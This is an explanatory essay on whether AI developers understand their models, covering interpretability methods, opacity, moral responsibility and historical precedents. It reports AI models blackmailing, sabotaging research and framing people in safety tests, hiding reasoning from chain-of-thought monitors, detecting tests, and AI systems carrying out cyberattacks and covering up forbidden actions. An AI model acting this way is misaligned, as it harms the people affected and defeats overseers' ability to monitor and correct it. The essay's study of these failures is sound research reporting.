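# Machines their makers do not understand: whether AI is the first, and who is responsible for what such machines do

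## What does it mean to say that a machine's makers do not understand it?

Large AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can write software, summarise contracts and hold a conversation, but the companies that build them openly admit that they cannot explain in detail how the systems do it. The best-known statement is in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. He writes that outsiders are right to be alarmed when they learn that developers do not understand their own creations, and calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology." OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had made a milder statement a year earlier. Its *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) contrasts neural networks with "most human creations", such as cars, which engineers can design, assess and repair from the specifications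 of their parts. Research into what the internal parts of an AI system do is called interpretability, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a summit in Geneva in 2024 that "we certainly have not solved" it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

Amodei claims both that developers do not understand AI systems and that this was not true of any earlier technology. To judge the second claim, we have to settle what "understand" means, because the word covers several kinds of knowledge and a maker can have some without the others. The meaning also matters for blame, because people who cause harm with a machine often say they did not know what it would do, and it is not obvious how much this excuses the people who built it.

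### How developers make a trained model

An ordinary program is a list of instructions that a person wrote. In Python, for instance, a piece of text must open and close with the same quotation mark, single or double. A programmer who wants an editor to close the text automatically can write a line or two of code that stores the opening mark and prints it again at the end. If the editor prints the wrong mark, the programmer reads those lines to look for the mistake.

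A trained model can do the same task although nobody wrote the rule. Its behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that set how strongly each part of a large calculation affects the next. The developer chooses the architecture (the layout of the calculation, usually a transformer for language models), the data, and a training objective, a formula for scoring the model's output. A language model is normally trained first to predict the next word or fragment of a text. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. An automatic procedure runs the model on a stretch of text, compares its prediction with what came next, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have improved the score. It then moves every weight a little in the better direction and goes on to the next stretch.

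If *E* is the error and *w* is one weight, the procedure replaces *w* with *w* − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*, where ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error rises as *w* rises and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose the model gives the correct closing quotation mark a probability of 0.6. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.51. After many adjustments, the probability might reach 0.99, which would lower the error to about 0.01. Nobody ever gives the procedure a rule about matching marks. The procedure adjusts billions of weights in this way over vast amounts of text, and later rounds of training use other objectives, such as a reward for answers that people prefer.

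Training produces a file of numbers. Something in those numbers does the same job as the programmer's two lines, but nobody can find it by reading the file. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a mechanism for matching quotation marks, but the researchers found it in small models in which they had forced most of the weights to zero to make the calculation easier to follow. They wrote, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." Amodei compares the process to growing a plant, where the gardener picks the species, light, water and trellis but does not decide where each leaf goes.

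### Five senses of "understanding"

A person who says they understand a machine may mean that they know any of the following:

1. the scientific principle, meaning the general laws that make such a machine possible
2. the procedure for making it, meaning a series of steps that reliably yields a working copy
3. the mechanism behind a given output, meaning which internal steps produced this result, and why
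4. how it will behave in a given situation
5. the limits within which it is safe to use

A person can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others, as a household refrigerator shows. Its owner can reliably predict that the milk will be cold tomorrow and may have no idea how the machine works. A physics student can explain the principle, that a liquid takes up heat as it evaporates, but could not build a refrigerator. An assembly worker can follow the procedure without knowing the physics. A repairer who traces a warm shelf to a blocked vent has found the mechanism behind one particular result. Knowledge of safe limits can be missing even when the other kinds are present. From the 1930s, manufacturers filled refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons because these gases did not burn and were not poisonous in a kitchen. The engineers knew the principle, the procedure and the mechanism,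 and could predict how the machine would cool. They did not know what the gas would do after it leaked until 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland worked out that it would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone.

With large language models, the gaps in understanding are in different places. The part developers know best is the procedure. The code for such a program "fills just a few screens", according to Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*. Amodei compares trained models to economies and snowflakes, which people understand "at the level of principles but not in detail". This may slightly overstate how well developers understand the principles. They know why the procedure reduces error, but have a much weaker grasp of why reducing error on text should produce a system that can translate or do mathematics.

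The admission of ignorance applies to the mechanism, even though researchers have access to it. In *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023), a post excerpted on Slashdot, Anthropic wrote that it understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, but not why the arithmetic leads to the behaviour. In Urbain's AFP article *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025), Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compared understanding a whole language model to fully understanding the human brain. Mark Crovella, a computer scientist at Boston University, said in the same article that the comparison is limited, because researchers can observe every neuron in a model but lack "the right way to interrogate that". In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the technical paper on the quotation-mark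 work, the researchers say that they "still understand very little" about neural networks, though interpretability has made real progress on parts of them.

Developers can predict only some of what a new model will do. They can be confident that it will write grammatical English, but it is much harder to say what it will do in a situation nobody has tried. During safety tests in 2025, Anthropic gave its Claude 4 model a set of fictional emails, and the model threatened to blackmail an engineer over an affair. Axios reported that Anthropic could not fully explain why. Amodei argues that because developers cannot see the mechanisms, they cannot "meaningfully predict" harmful behaviour or rule it out.

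People can predict what a machine will do without knowing its mechanism, as refrigerator owners do by relying on its track record. A track record is a good guide as long as future use resembles past use, so it is a poor guide to a product that strangers use for anything they can type. It is even less reliable if a model might behave well only when someone is testing it. Amodei says that testing for deceit by watching a model's outward behaviour is a bit like asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. According to Axios, AI companies answer that people need not fully understand a technology to trust it. That is true of many machines, but trusting one without an explanation of how it works requires some other evidence that it is safe.

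Evidence of that kind has been getting harder to produce. Users find ways to trick models despite the filters developers put on them. The number of possible tricks ("jailbreaks") is huge, and a developer learns of one only when somebody finds it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on an unreleased system it called Model 2. The company was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests had stopped registering increases in ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model at the time because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. In each case, the developer did not know the limits of what its machine could do. Either a full account of the mechanism or a harder test might have revealed them.

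### Opacity

Philosophers and social scientists call a system opaque when a person cannot follow its inner steps. Sociologist Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) separates three reasons for this: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and complexity of machine learning itself. Suppose a bank uses a trained model to turn down a loan. The applicant may not understand the decision because the bank will not disclose the model. If the bank does disclose it, the applicant may not be able to read it. If the applicant hires a specialist, the specialist may still fail, because the decision depends on a vast number of weights acting together rather than on a short chain of reasons.

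Disclosure removes secrecy, and training or a paid expert makes up for a lack of skill, but neither helps much with scale. Amodei's claim is only about scale and complexity, since Anthropic knows its own secrets and employs plenty of specialists. An injured customer or a court will usually face all three obstacles, and a company that truthfully says nobody can explain its model may also be withholding much that it could explain.

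The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave a more exact definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, most of which run through too many steps too quickly for any group of people to reproduce in practice. Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and a time. A model can be opaque to the doctor who consults it and less so to its developer, and opacity that is not essential can lift as people learn more.

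The weak point is the phrase "relevant elements". Claus Beisbart, in *Opacity thought through* (2021), asks how finely to divide the process. If the elements are large stages of the calculation, a scientist may well know all of the few there are, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

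Beisbart's version suits trained models better. A developer can look up any weight or any single multiplication, but looking up a million more would not bring them closer to the reason for an answer. His version also makes opacity a matter of degree, so we can ask whether a language model is *more* opaque than a climate simulation or a nineteenth-century boiler, instead of sorting machines into those we understand and those we do not.

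### Responsibility, accountability and liability

In everyday speech, people use "responsible" for several relations between a person and a harm. A person is morally responsible for an outcome when it would be fitting to blame or praise them for it. Causing the outcome is not enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion but may not deserve blame for it.

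Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The standard case is a minister who must answer to parliament, which may call for the minister's resignation. Publishing information is not enough on Bovens' definition, because nobody in particular is there to question it. Liability is narrower than accountability, and is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to undergo punishment for it.

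Blame, legal liability and the duty to answer for an accident can fall on different people. Suppose a lift door closes on a passenger's hand because of a flaw in one sensor that the manufacturer's careful inspections missed. The manufacturer's engineers do not deserve blame, but in the United States the manufacturer would normally be liable, since product law there covers manufacturing defects without proof of carelessness. The building's manager has to take the maintenance records to a safety inspector and answer questions about them, even if the records are perfect. Now suppose a lift engineer from another firm visited the day before, noticed the door hesitate and did not bother to mention it. That engineer deserves blame, but in many countries would not have to pay compensation or answer to anyone.

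Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The control condition requires that the person acted with enough freedom, which many take to mean that they could have done otherwise. The knowledge condition concerns what the person was aware of. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. To deserve blame, it seems, John must have known what he was doing, that it was wrong or had the features that made it wrong, what might follow, and (some would add) that he had an alternative. If he thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. Most philosophers think he loses that excuse if his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a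 warning sign above the button.

Philosophers disagree about how much John must have foreseen. Some hold that he must have believed this kind of injury, a broken arm, could result, while others hold that he need only have believed someone might get hurt. The difference matters a great deal for AI developers, who seldom foresee the particular harm but nearly always know that some harm is possible. A minority of philosophers, cited in the encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, treat knowledge as part of control. The reason is easy to see with machines, since nobody can steer with a lever without knowing what it does.

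It counts against John that he could predict the fall, or would have predicted it if he had read the sign. He does not need to know how the treadmill's motor works. AI developers mostly admit to not knowing the mechanism, and this ignorance likewise affects their blame only to the extent that it leaves them unable to predict what a model will do or to say where it stops being safe. A similar distinction applies to control. A developer has little control over any single answer that a model gives to a stranger, but it decides whether strangers get the model at all. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2.

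## How much do developers understand about today's AI systems?

Developers still say they do not understand their systems, and their statements from 2026 are as much about what the systems will do as about how they work. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that modern AI is "grown more than designed" and that people cannot assume it follows human principles by default. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, also quotes him as saying that as AI overtakes people at one thing after another, "it is becoming increasingly difficult to understand exactly how capable it is." Altman said at about the same time that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

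虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a piece on the business news site Huxiu whose title means roughly "Silicon Valley's talk of putting the brakes on AI must not scare us", rejects this way of talking and attacks Pachocki's essay. The Chinese commentator argues that the word "grown" turns engineers into gardeners, who are only partly responsible for what their plants do. A seed sprouts by itself, whereas people define every step of training, from the data to the computing budget, and decide when it stops and when the public gets the model. The commentator accepts that nobody understands the representations in the middle of the network, but maintains that the principles are understood.

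*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares the team's work at Anthropic with biology. Evolution follows simple principles and produces intricate organisms, and a simple training algorithm that people designed likewise produces complicated mechanisms. The claims that AI is well understood and that nobody understands it can both be right. People who make the first claim usually mean the training procedure and the arithmetic, while people who make the second mean the mechanism behind a given answer, or what a model will do in a new situation.

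They do differ over the scientific principles, though less than it first seems. The commentator says that people know the principles but concedes that there is no mature theory of generalisation, that is, of how a model will handle cases unlike the examples it learned from. This is a large concession, since Pachocki calls generalisation "the fundamental challenge" of alignment, by which he means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. Reece (2026) reproduces the passage in *Alignment and distrust*.

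### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

Interpretability researchers study the part of these systems that both sides agree nobody understands. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They could not read off what each artificial neuron does, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. This is probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several.

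The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the neurons of the first. The second network has 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, calls the result a "replacement model". To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the passages of text that activate it. If those passages are all about Texas, they label it a Texas feature.

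Next, for one particular prompt, they calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the activity of later features and the chance of each possible next word. They then discard weak connections and group features with similar meanings to produce a diagram that a person can read.

But the diagram describes the replacement model, and the original may work differently. So the researchers turn some features up or down in the original and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

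In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It correctly answered "Austin", but it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the diagram, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, found using a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a phrase about Dallas, there would have been no Texas step to replace. The researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut as well.

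The method also turned up unexpected evidence that Claude, which produces text one word at a time, sometimes plans a rhyme before it starts the line. The researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and had it write the second. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they switched on a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended in that word 70% of the time. They found signs of planning in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their features did not capture it.

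### How Claude adds 36 and 59

At school, people learn to add numbers such as 36 and 59 from the right. Six and nine make 15, so they write down 5 and carry 1. Then 3, 5 and 1 make 9, so the answer is 95.

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without carrying a 1, using two routes that run in parallel. The first is approximate. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for a sum near 92. The second route deals only with the last digits. It includes a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The first route is imprecise and the second fits 5, 15, 25 and so on equally well, but together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

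The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in school, in which you carry the 1. They traced the calculation again in this longer conversation and found that the model had used the same two routes to reach 95. They attribute this to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition in separate ways. Its training data contain many explanations by people who carry the 1, and it learned to produce similar text. At least in this case, then, the model's account of its method is not evidence of how it got the answer.

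The last-digit feature was also active in texts with no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where an observation had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. They leave for later work the question of how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

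### How much of a model researchers can explain

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are the successes, and even in those they explain only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The method does not explain the behaviour of the model's "attention" layers, which move information from one word to another. The researchers took that behaviour as given for each prompt. When the method works, a trained researcher can usually see within an hour or two how the model produced a word or number, though testing the explanation takes longer. Most of the published prompts are short, and researchers could probably explain a much smaller share of the steps a model takes when it works for hours on a software project.

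If researchers inspect a model for harmful aims and find none, the result should reassure them only a little, because there is "a significant chance" that they missed one.

Since then, two of the best-known interpretability teams have adopted more modest aims. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and would work directly on safety problems where it could measure progress. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said one influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks, and now prefers research likely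 to help with safety within 18 months. Neither team has concluded that a full understanding of these networks is impossible.

Anthropic's newer tools suit the new aim. One of them, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, lists the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number would change if each input number changed slightly. Researchers average many such tables, taken at different places in a large body of text, into a single rule for translating the activity in one layer into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts the activity into clusters, calculates a separate table for each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests it picked up the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though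 they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. With the Dallas prompt, a good lens would show "Texas" partway through, but not how the model got from there to "Austin", which the older method tries to trace.

OpenAI has invested heavily in a simpler approach that does not require examining the weights. Reasoning models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and a person or another model can read it for signs of trouble. This approach is becoming less useful. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic has found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. The Huxiu commentator lists Pachocki's reasons for the decline: models mix their reasoning with conversation and software tool use,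 they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and stronger initial training lets them do more of the work without writing it out. Researchers can see more inside a model with their instruments than they could in 2024, but models have begun to leave much of their reasoning out of the text that people can read.

### What developers can predict

Developers are best at predicting a model's average error. As they use more computation in training, the model's error on new text falls along a smooth curve, so they can fit the curve to small models and extend it to a large one. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI used the formula *L* = *a* · *C*ᵇ + *c*, where *L* is the error, *C* is the amount of computation, and *c* is the error that would remain however much computation was used. The exponent *b* is negative, so the rest of the error shrinks as *C* grows. If *b* were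 −0.05, for example, ten times the computation would cut that part of the error by about 11%, since 10 to the power of −0.05 is about 0.89. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation.

The company also used smaller models to predict GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems, with fair success. Other abilities did not follow a trend. In one test, the model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did very well.

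A model's average error over all kinds of text does not show which abilities have improved. A small fall could come from better punctuation or from a new skill at breaking into computers, and the curve would look the same. Developers can influence which abilities improve, but this does not mean they know how much those abilities will improve. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Pachocki says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research if it concentrated on that, but considers AI research more urgent.

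A model's behavior is harder to predict than its abilities. In a safety test, a Claude 4 model threatened to blackmail an engineer. Anthropic investigated, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives what the researchers think is most of the explanation. The model's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, without cases in which it used software tools to act. The test was unlike a chat, and the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in its first round of training, which included science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Consistent with this explanation, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers reached their explanation by varying the training and the tests, without tracing the mechanism inside the model.

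They then tried to correct the fault. In three tests that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it misbehaved 22% of the time on average. The obvious remedy, training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, only brought the rate down to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. A much smaller set of quite different examples, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, did just as well. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour.

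Anthropic had trained one of its commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on examples that resembled the blackmail test, and the model then almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. In situations very different from those examples, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, so someone who looked only at the blackmail score would have wrongly thought the problem was solved. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why their better methods work, which they say limits their ability to predict how the methods will behave in new settings. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to anticipate how its training will affect its models' alignment.

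Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the faults on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

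This partly answers another of the Huxiu commentator's objections. Pachocki hopes that automated researchers will help to solve alignment, and the commentator replies that this means using something nobody understands to solve the problem of not understanding it. If an independent test can confirm that a fault has gone, it matters little whether anyone understands the agent that corrected it. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults for which public tests already exist. A developer has no such test for a fault that nobody has thought of, and new kinds of work make such faults more likely. In the passage that Reece reproduces, Pachocki writes that as models become more capable, they end up in environments less and less like their training, and "it can be hard for us to be sure how they will act."

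### Where a model stops being safe

Nobody can list every situation in which a general-purpose model might do harm, so developers infer its safe limits from tests and experience. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the tests for blackmail and similar misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this result does not guarantee the same behavior outside the tests, and that their audits cannot yet rule out cases in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic on its own. In May 2026 they did not think models were capable enough for a failure like blackmail to be catastrophic. The limits are even less clear when models work autonomously with other AI agents. According to Axios, developers do not know what their models can do in those conditions.

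Developers sometimes find a limit only after a model has crossed it. By December, Lindsey could cite cases of Claude and other AI systems carrying out cyberattacks on real people and computer systems, and trying to cover up forbidden actions. His team now investigates such incidents to learn what the model was representing internally when it acted and what in the situation influenced it.

The Huxiu commentator argues that being unable to explain AI does not mean being unable to control it, just as nobody can predict the full chain of causes in a financial crisis, yet nobody concludes that the market economy has escaped human control. The general point is sound, because a developer can restrict a model or shut it down without knowing why it gave a particular answer. Pachocki says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling if necessary. But someone has to judge when that is necessary, which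 requires a fair idea of what the model can do and where it becomes dangerous. The comparison with financial crises is also not very reassuring, since regulators have studied them for centuries and still miss some until it is too late.

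## Which earlier technologies worked before anyone could explain them?

Machine learning researchers were arguing about this history five years before ChatGPT came out. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google won an award at NIPS, a leading conference in the field, for a paper he wrote with Ben Recht. In his acceptance speech he complained that "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017), meaning that the field relied on tricks that worked well although hardly anyone understood why. Alchemists also made real discoveries by trial and error, but they believed they could turn base metals into gold.

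Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Facebook, found the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineers have almost always built things before theorists could explain them, and listed the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. Attacking engineers for lacking a theory, he wrote, was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz." He wrote that theorists prefer simple phenomena and have little reason to study a complicated one until it has practical importance. He also thought that insisting on theory had already done harm, because researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years when nobody could guarantee that training them would succeed.

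Rahimi replied in *Response to Yann LeCun* that he did not think the problem was one of theory. He wanted "simple experiments and simple theorems" that would let newcomers learn what experienced people like LeCun knew by intuition. According to the news article *Google AI Expert*, he and several colleagues suggested in a later paper removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still worked. An engineer can run tests like these without deep theory, so the two men disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests.

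If LeCun is right about the history, Amodei's claim that AI developers' ignorance is "essentially unprecedented" looks wrong. But LeCun was writing about scientific principles, while Amodei is mostly concerned with how a machine produces a particular result, and the makers of the machines on LeCun's list often knew a great deal about how those machines worked.

### Steam engines

Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built his first successful steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a coal mine. Steam from a boiler filled a cylinder beneath a piston. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam, which left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The piston pulled down one end of a rocking beam, and the other end lifted the pump rods. An engineer could explain what any valve or rod was for and replace it when it broke.

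James Watt, an instrument maker in Glasgow, improved the engine because he could follow its mechanism. While repairing a model of Newcomen's engine in the 1760s, he noticed that the cold water cooled the cylinder as well as the steam, so much of the next charge of steam went into reheating the metal. He therefore condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot, and he patented this arrangement in 1769. Around the same time, the engineer John Smeaton built a small experimental engine and varied one thing at a time to find the best proportions, which is close to what Rahimi was asking for.

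Steam engines were in use before anyone had a sound theory of how heat produces work. In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, wrote that the theory of the steam engine was "very little understood" and that people were still improving it almost by chance. He showed that there is a limit to the work an engine can get from a given amount of heat, and that this limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works, not on whether it uses steam or some other vapour. Carnot mistakenly thought of heat as a fluid that passed through the engine without loss. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson corrected this in about 1850, when they set out the laws of thermodynamics.

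In modern form, the greatest possible efficiency is 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*h is the temperature of the heat source and *T*c that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 30°C (303 kelvin), the limit is about 19%. Newcomen's engines turned roughly 1% or less of the heat in their coal into work. An engineer in 1800 could see that an engine wasted coal but could not calculate how much of the waste was avoidable.

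LeCun is right that the steam engine came before thermodynamics, and Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* also describes how the laws of thermodynamics slowly emerged from practical work on engines. But some of the relevant science was older than the engine. Otto von Guericke had demonstrated the force of atmospheric pressure in the 1650s, and Denis Papin had moved a piston by condensing steam in 1690. Historians disagree about how much of this Newcomen knew. Steam engineers understood the mechanism and had part of the science. They were much less sure of the limits within which an engine was safe, and boiler explosions harmed people who lived nearby.

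### Telescopes, aeroplanes and ships

The telescope fits LeCun's claim less well. Scholars had written about refraction for centuries before Hans Lipperhey, a Dutch spectacle maker, applied for a patent on a telescope in 1608. The astronomer Johannes Kepler had explained in 1604 how the lens of the eye forms an image, and in 1611 he published an account of how telescopes work. He did not have the exact law of refraction, which Willebrord Snell found about ten years later, but an approximation for small angles was enough for him to design a better telescope with two convex lenses. Spectacles support LeCun's claim more strongly, because Italian craftsmen were making them in the late thirteenth century, probably by trial and error.

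In the brief period when nobody could explain the telescope, people argued about whether to trust it. Galileo could show visitors a distant building through it and let them walk over to check, but they had no such way to check Jupiter's moons. Martin Horky, a young Bohemian who attended a demonstration in Bologna in 1610, wrote to Kepler that the telescope worked wonderfully on earth but deceived people in the heavens. He was wrong about Jupiter, but it was reasonable to ask whether an instrument that worked in one setting would work in another. Kepler's optics helped settle the question by explaining why distance should make no difference.

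Theory could also mislead telescope makers. Isaac Newton concluded that a lens telescope could never be free of coloured fringes, and his authority discouraged people from trying to remove them. In about 1730 Chester Moor Hall, an English barrister, largely removed them by combining two kinds of glass. This partly supports LeCun's complaint that researchers gave up on neural networks too soon because of theoretical objections.

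LeCun's remark that the aeroplane came before aerodynamics is half true. Mathematicians had written down equations for the flow of air long before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, but nobody could use them to design a wing. The brothers relied on a formula based on measurements:

*L* = *k* · *S* · *V*² · *C*

Here *L* is the lift, *S* the area of the wing, *V* the speed of the air, *C* a number for the wing's shape and angle, and *k* a constant for the pressure of moving air. When the Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, they suspected the published figures. They built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 small wings. They also concluded that *k* should be about 0.0033 in the units of the time, not the accepted 0.005, which would overestimate the lift by about 50%.

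The Wright brothers could predict how much a wing would lift, but they could not derive the answer from the physics of air. Martin Kutta, Nikolai Joukowsky and Ludwig Prandtl supplied most of the theory needed to do so between 1902 and 1918. The brothers did know what every wire and hinge on their machine did, because they had put each one there.

Radio shows how much LeCun's argument depends on which theory he picks. He contrasts radio with information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948, decades after the first broadcasts. But James Clerk Maxwell's equations implied radio waves in the 1860s, before anyone had built a transmitter.

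According to Quanta Magazine, people designed ships' hulls by experience for thousands of years before the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids precisely, appeared in the nineteenth century. Experience worked well as long as a new ship resembled the old ones. The Swedish warship *Vasa* had two full gun decks, which was unusual in Sweden, and her builders had no way to calculate whether she would stay upright. Before she sailed, an admiral had thirty men run from side to side across the deck, but he stopped the test after three runs because she was rolling so badly. She set out anyway in August 1628, sailed little more than a kilometre and sank in a light wind. An official inquiry found no one guilty. In 1746, Pierre Bouguer published a usable method for calculating a ship's stability.

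### Medicines

Medicines are a stronger precedent for AI than engines or aircraft, because their makers often do not know how they work. A drug company can know a painkiller's exact chemical structure and make a million identical pills without knowing what the drug does in the body to relieve pain.

Surgeons have used general anaesthesia since the 1840s. William Morton gave a patient ether in a famous public operation in Boston in 1846, and chloroform followed a year later. At the turn of the century, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient needs. Modern measurements fit this pattern well. Anaesthetists measure potency by the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin. This is about 0.75% of normal air pressure for halothane and about 104% for nitrous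 oxide, which requires a pressure chamber. Halothane is well over a hundred times as potent, but it also dissolves far better in oil. Multiplying each concentration by the gas's solubility in oil gives similar results, about 1.7 for halothane (0.0075 × 224) and 1.5 for nitrous oxide (1.04 × 1.4).

For much of the twentieth century, many scientists thought anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells, because a drug's solubility in oil was a good predictor of its strength. Later evidence pointed to proteins instead, and chemists found compounds that dissolve well in oil but are not anaesthetics. Researchers have identified proteins that matter for several of the drugs, but they still cannot fully explain how anaesthetics cause unconsciousness.

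Some patients died because doctors did not know how chloroform worked. From 1848 on, healthy people occasionally died suddenly under the drug, and doctors argued for decades about whether it stopped the breathing or the heart. Those who thought it stopped the breathing advised anaesthetists to watch the patient's breathing and ignore the pulse. In 1911 the physician Goodman Levy showed in cats that chloroform could cause a fatal heart rhythm when adrenaline was present, and that this happened under light anaesthesia. A cautious doctor who gave a frightened patient very little chloroform could therefore have been increasing the danger.

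Lithium came into psychiatry through a mistaken theory. In the 1940s John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist, suspected that a poison in the body caused mania, and he injected guinea pigs with substances found in urine. He used a lithium salt because it dissolved easily. The animals became calm, perhaps only because the lithium had made them ill. He then gave lithium to ten patients with mania and reported in 1949 that they improved. Doctors still prescribe it, and researchers still disagree about how it works. The effective dose is not far below a poisonous one, so doctors use blood tests to keep patients within safe limits.

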